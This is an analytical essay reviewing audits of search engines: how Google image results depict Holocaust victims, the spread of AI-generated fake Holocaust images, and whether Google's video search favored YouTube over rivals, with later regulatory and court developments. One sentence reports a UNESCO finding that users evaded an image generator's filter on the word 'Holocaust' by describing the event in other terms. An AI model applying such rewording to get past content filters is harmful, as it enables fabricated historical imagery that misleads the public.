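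The results contradicted both expectations. Women made up about 40 percent of the people shown, and less than half in every country. Minors made up 14.4 percent. About 76 percent of the results showed the context of atrocity.

Girls were more prominent than boys. The paper states that 20.1 percent of minors were girls and 10.1 percent were boys, which cannot be right because the two percentages should add up to 100. They make sense as the share of minors among all the women and girls shown and among all the men and boys. On that reading, if 40 percent of the people shown were female, about 14 percent of everyone would be minors, close to the reported total, and about 57 percent of the minors would be girls.

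The authors conclude that Google shows Holocaust victims "as primarily older males". However, the software's average age estimate was 28, and men were only about three and a half years older than women, so "older" is true only in comparison with the women.

The male majority is less certain than it might seem from such a large dataset. The software analyzed about 36,000 faces, or roughly eight per image, so one photograph of a crowded men's barracks could count as dozens of men. The same photographs probably appeared in searches from several countries. The researchers did not check whether the people pictured were victims. Some may have been perpetrators or politicians at commemorations, as the researchers acknowledge, and many of those would have been men.

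The audit also compares Google's results with how museums and the press have traditionally depicted the Holocaust, rather than with the actual proportions of women and children among the dead. It therefore shows that Google does not reproduce the traditional emphasis on women and children, but it does not show whether the results misrepresent who the victims were.

The remaining hypotheses concerned emotions and differences between countries. As the authors had expected, women looked happy or smiled slightly more often than men, but they looked calm less often. The authors had also predicted that women would show less anger and disgust than men, but they did not. The number of Holocaust memorials in a country was not significantly related to how often its results showed people or atrocities, and its level of gender equality was not significantly related to the share of women shown.

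Countries from which more victims came had fewer images containing people, contrary to the prediction. The correlation was moderate (−0.41, p = 0.015) and would narrowly miss the stricter threshold of 0.0125 under a standard correction for four such tests.

Results still varied widely from place to place. Every image for the Hebrew queries from Israel included people, compared with fewer than 60 percent in Sweden and Croatia. Almost all the Italian results showed the context of atrocity, while fewer than half of the Serbian and Hebrew ones did.

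### AI-generated images

The 2020 and 2021 audits took place before image generators came into common use. These can now produce convincing photographs of events that never happened. Some companies try to prevent this, but according to the UNESCO report, users could get around a filter on the word "Holocaust" in OpenAI's image generator by describing the event in other words.

The most direct evidence that fabricated pictures reach search results concerns Facebook. Chi Onwurah MP (2026) published a text on the Auschwitz Museum's demand that platforms take responsibility for fake images of the camp. According to the text, a growing number of Facebook results for "Auschwitz" are AI-generated images and misleading posts, and the fake images exploit the trust people place in documentary photographs. Facebook's search covers its own platform, so the same may not be true of image results on Google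 or Bing.

Other warnings from early 2026 also concern social media. The open letter *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Gedenkstätten Hamburg, 2026) describes a surge of fabricated content about National Socialism in the preceding months. CBS News reports concern that pictures of seemingly well-fed prisoners suggest conditions in the camps were not so bad.

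The 2025 audit of Google does not show how common fabricated pictures are in web search, because the researchers did not verify the images. The method of the 2020 study could help to find out, because a historian who tried to match a fabricated picture against museum collections would find no original. But a missing match would not prove that a picture was fake, because online collections do not contain every genuine photograph.

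Some people now turn to AI chatbots instead of image search. Makhortykh reports in Politik & Kultur that in a 2025 survey of 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, 18.6 percent of American respondents and 12.7 percent of German respondents had used AI chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. He points out that a chatbot answers the question directly, so its users have less reason to visit the website of a museum or archive.

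## Which websites supply video search results, and does Google favour YouTube?

In February 2020, YouTube supplied most of the top video results on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo but only about a third of the English-language ones on Google, which owns YouTube. Google was also the only engine that returned nothing from YouTube's main competitors. Urman and colleagues reported both findings in their 2021 video study and suggested that Google might be demoting those competitors. The evidence for this is weak, and Google has since changed how it selects videos.

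A search engine shows own-content bias if it favors its owner's services by promoting them or demoting their competitors. This bias is one possible cause of search concentration, in which a few websites supply most of the top results.

The study's 31 topics included American presidential candidates, the wars in Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, vaccination, conspiracy theories and several historical events. Virtual agents searched for these topics in English and Russian on the video search pages of Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and the authors analyzed the first ten videos each agent received.

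The paper gives a total of 188 agents, which is probably a misprint for 168. The study ran two agents on each of 84 machines, which makes 168, and the 34 agents assigned to Yandex are about a fifth of that total, as expected with five engines. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results, which are averages over the agents that finished their searches.

### Counting websites

The authors used two main measures. Source diversity is the number of different websites, or domains, among the top ten results for a query. The second measure is the share of those results that each domain supplies. Two invented pages of ten results show the difference:

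| Website | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 5 | 8 |
| CNN | 1 | 1 |
| The New York Times | 1 | 1 |
| The Guardian | 1 | 0 |
| Al Jazeera | 1 | 0 |
| BBC | 1 | 0 |
| **Distinct domains** | **6** | **3** |
| **YouTube's share** | **50%** | **80%** |

Page A has twice as many domains as page B, yet half of its videos still come from YouTube. The number of domains and YouTube's share are linked, because a page full of YouTube videos has little room for other sites. On Bing, 87 percent of the English results came from YouTube. This left an average of 1.3 places in ten for other sites, so pages could average at most 2.3 domains, including YouTube.

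Google's top ten video results came from about six domains per query. For English queries, most of the other engines' results came from two or three domains, and Yandex had the second-highest number. The table shows YouTube's share of the top ten results and the largest share held by any other site.

| Engine | YouTube, English | YouTube, Russian | Largest other site, English | Largest other site, Russian |
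|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 87% | 89% | MSN, 4% | Mail.ru, 2% |
| Yahoo | 75% | 88% | MSNBC and MSN, 5% each | four sites, 2% each |
| DuckDuckGo | 64% | 92% | MSNBC, 4% | Mail.ru, 2% |
| Google | 34% | 44% | The New York Times, 4% | Deutsche Welle, 8% |
| Yandex | 21% | 60% | Vimeo, 41% | OK.ru, 21% |

YouTube also took first place most often, except for English queries on Yandex, where Vimeo did. Urman and colleagues conclude that concentration was stronger for English queries, because three engines ranked YouTube first more often for them. However, their other figures suggest stronger concentration for Russian queries, for which every engine drew on slightly fewer domains and gave YouTube a larger share of the top ten.

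The authors worry that a few "content providers" shape what users can choose from, but the study counts YouTube as one source even though many different producers post videos there. Ten YouTube videos from ten broadcasters would therefore score as less diverse than ten articles from five newspapers, two from each.

The study can't show how video search depicts history, because the authors recorded which sites supplied the videos but not what the videos contained. The team had coded content in its work on Holocaust images. Five of the video study's topics were historical: the Holocaust, the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the Armenian genocide and the two world wars. A museum's lecture and a denialist's monologue, if both were on YouTube, would each count as one YouTube result. The authors found no consistent differences in source diversity between types of topic.

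### Did Google demote YouTube's competitors?

To test whether Google favours its own content, Urman and colleagues compared it with search engines that do not own YouTube. They expected a Google that promoted YouTube to show more YouTube videos than the other engines, but it showed far fewer than the other Western ones. However, Vimeo, Dailymotion and the Russian platform Rutube each appeared at least once on every engine except Google, so they suggest that any bias might involve demoting YouTube's competitors.

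These platforms were so rare on the other Western engines that their absence from Google could be partly due to chance. On Bing, Dailymotion supplied 1 percent of the English results and Rutube 1 percent of the Russian ones, or about three videos in each set of 310. YouTube's share of results on Google was less than half its share on Bing. If Google had reduced the two smaller platforms in the same proportion, it would have returned about three of their videos across both languages, which is not far from the zero it did return. Yahoo's Russian results make the absence harder to attribute to chance. Vimeo and Rutube each supplied 2 percent of them, so by the same calculation Google would have returned about six of their videos.

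Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo may not be independent points of comparison. All three often returned MSN and MSNBC for English queries, as we would expect if they shared an index. Microsoft owns both MSN and Bing, but MSN's share was slightly higher on Yahoo than on Bing, so there is no sign in these figures that Bing favored MSN.

A preference for news sites could explain much of Google's pattern. After YouTube, its most frequent sources in English were The New York Times, Al Jazeera, The Guardian and CNN, and its leading Russian-language sources were also news organizations. News pages would have displaced results from every video platform, and the platforms that were already rare could have disappeared. Some of their videos may still have appeared inside news articles. If an article contained a video hosted by Dailymotion, the study would have counted the news site as the source.

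The authors acknowledge that the choice of queries also matters. Most of the topics were political or historical, and news organizations publish many videos about these. Searches for music or short films might have brought up Vimeo. But all five engines received the same queries, so the topics alone can't explain why only Google left out the competitors. The topics combined with a preference for news sites could explain it.

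Better evidence of favoritism comes from a different part of Google, the video carousel on the main results page. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal's *Google steers users to YouTube over rivals*, published in July 2020, chose 98 videos that publishers had posted in nearly identical form on YouTube and on either Facebook or Dailymotion. They picked videos that had drawn more engagement on YouTube's competitors. On March 3, 2020, a week after the agents' searches in Frankfurt, automated browsers in Virginia searched Google for each exact title, and 82 of the searches returned a carousel. The YouTube copy came first in 95 percent of the carousels for Facebook videos and 82 percent of those for Dailymotion videos.

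One group of 26 videos came from the pop culture site Den of Geek. The Dailymotion copies had on average 1,100 times as many views as the YouTube copies, partly because Den of Geek embedded them in its own pages. YouTube still came first in two-thirds of the carousels. Dailymotion filled 43 percent of the places, so Google had not excluded it from searches for the videos' titles.

Unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that Google's engineers had made changes that favored YouTube. A Google spokeswoman denied any preference and said views and comments did not affect ranking. The Journal's tests were a closer comparison than the video study because they matched copies of the same video. But they covered only Google, so it is unclear whether another engine would also have put the YouTube copy first. Dirk Lewandowski, a search engine researcher in Hamburg, considered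 the method sound but pointed out that there is no objectively fair ranking to compare the results with.

YouTube's share of results differed greatly between the carousel and the video search page. SEOZoom's *Google and video* puts YouTube's share of the video links on Google's main results page at 84.59 percent for news and trending searches. The figure seems to come from the search-data company NewzDash, which tracked American mobile results in 2020. YouTube's share on Google was therefore not always low for news topics.

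### The limit of two results per site

In Urman and colleagues' data, YouTube supplied 34 percent of results for English and 44 percent for Russian, or about three and four videos per query. These figures contradict their claim that six domains in ten results fit Google's declared principle of showing no more than two results from one domain. Under that principle, YouTube's share could not have exceeded 20 percent. A page can include six domains and still have five YouTube videos, as Page A in the invented example shows.

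The principle was also looser than the paper suggests. Google said in June 2019 that users "usually" wouldn't see more than two listings from one site, according to the article the paper cites, Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results*. The change applied to Google's main web results, but not to special features such as video snippets. Google still says the limit applies generally, with exceptions for particular searches.

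The change had little effect even in the main results. Moz, a search-marketing company, compared results for 10,000 keywords and found that average diversity had risen from 90.23 to 90.72 percent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Moz* (2019). The limit is therefore unlikely to explain Google's lead in video search.

### Google's video results during the pandemic

*A complicated picture* (Wang, 2023), a study of Google alone, gives a better idea of where the diversity came from. Wang examined video search results for 17 queries about COVID-19, such as "coronavirus and mask". Working in New York, Wang and two students collected 13,084 entries from first pages of results, for content published between March 7 and May 23, 2020, and coded what kind of page each entry led to.

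Seventy percent of the results were articles in which text was the main content and video an addition. YouTube pages made up 12 percent. Another 6 percent were pages where a publisher, usually a broadcaster, presented videos without an article.

Broadcasters and print media together supplied 69 percent of the articles, which supports the explanation that Google favored news sites. YouTube's share was much lower than its 34 percent in the earlier video study, but the two figures don't show a decline over time, because Wang used only English queries about one news event, while the earlier study also covered subjects such as UFOs and virtual reality.

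Wang's data can't show whether Google demoted Vimeo or Dailymotion. Neither is on the list of 31 leading sources, but Wang defined a source as the producer of a video, not the site that hosted it, so a CNN report counted as CNN's wherever it appeared. Broadcasters made 53 percent of the videos in the YouTube results, and public health authorities, individuals and other non-media producers made 33 percent.

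Wang also noticed that most of the leading sources had some partnership with Google and suggested that Google might reward its partners, which would be a broader favoritism than own-content bias. Wang cautioned that this is not statistical evidence. Some of the links are loose, such as CNBC's with Google Assistant, and Wang does not compare the leading sources with less prominent publishers. Since Google runs funding and training programs for many news organizations, a list of large publishers would probably include many partners even if partnership had no effect on ranking.

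### Changes since 2020

Google has removed the type of page that dominated Wang's results. In *Video mode now only shows pages where video is the main content*, Benavente (2023) announced that from December 4, 2023, results in video mode would lead only to pages whose main purpose is to show a video. Search Engine Land explains that video mode is broadly what users see under the video tab. The change excludes blog posts with a supplementary video and pages that list several equally prominent videos.

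The change would exclude most of the articles with videos and some of the publishers' video pages, so Google's lead in source diversity may have shrunk or disappeared. YouTube's share may have risen, although typical Vimeo and Dailymotion pages would still qualify because their main content is also a video. No published audit appears to have repeated the comparison of engines since the change, so the 2020 figures may not describe Google today.

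### What regulators and courts have decided

On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favoring its own services in search, but the ruling does not cover video. The fine was imposed under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services more favorably than similar ones from other companies. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) lists the services concerned, which include shopping, flights, maps, translation and games, but not YouTube.

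The omission does not clear Google of favoring YouTube. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists YouTube among the Google services that the Commission designated in 2023 as important gateways between businesses and users. According to Rijo, the Commission asked three questions about each service: whether it was distinct from Google Search, whether other companies offered similar services that also appeared in the results, and whether Google treated its own more favorably. For YouTube, the answer to the first two would probably be yes, but the video study could not resolve the third.

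The video platform Rumble sued Google in January 2021, alleging that it promoted YouTube in search results. In May 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Rumble had sued too late, because the alleged conduct would have affected it as early as April 2014 and the law allowed four years to sue. He did not address the substance of the claims, according to MediaPost's *Google Defeats Rumble Antitrust Suit*. Rumble appealed, and in November 2025 Google asked the appeals court not to revive the case (Koenig, 2025, *Google Tells 9th Circ. Not To Revive Rumble Antitrust Case*).
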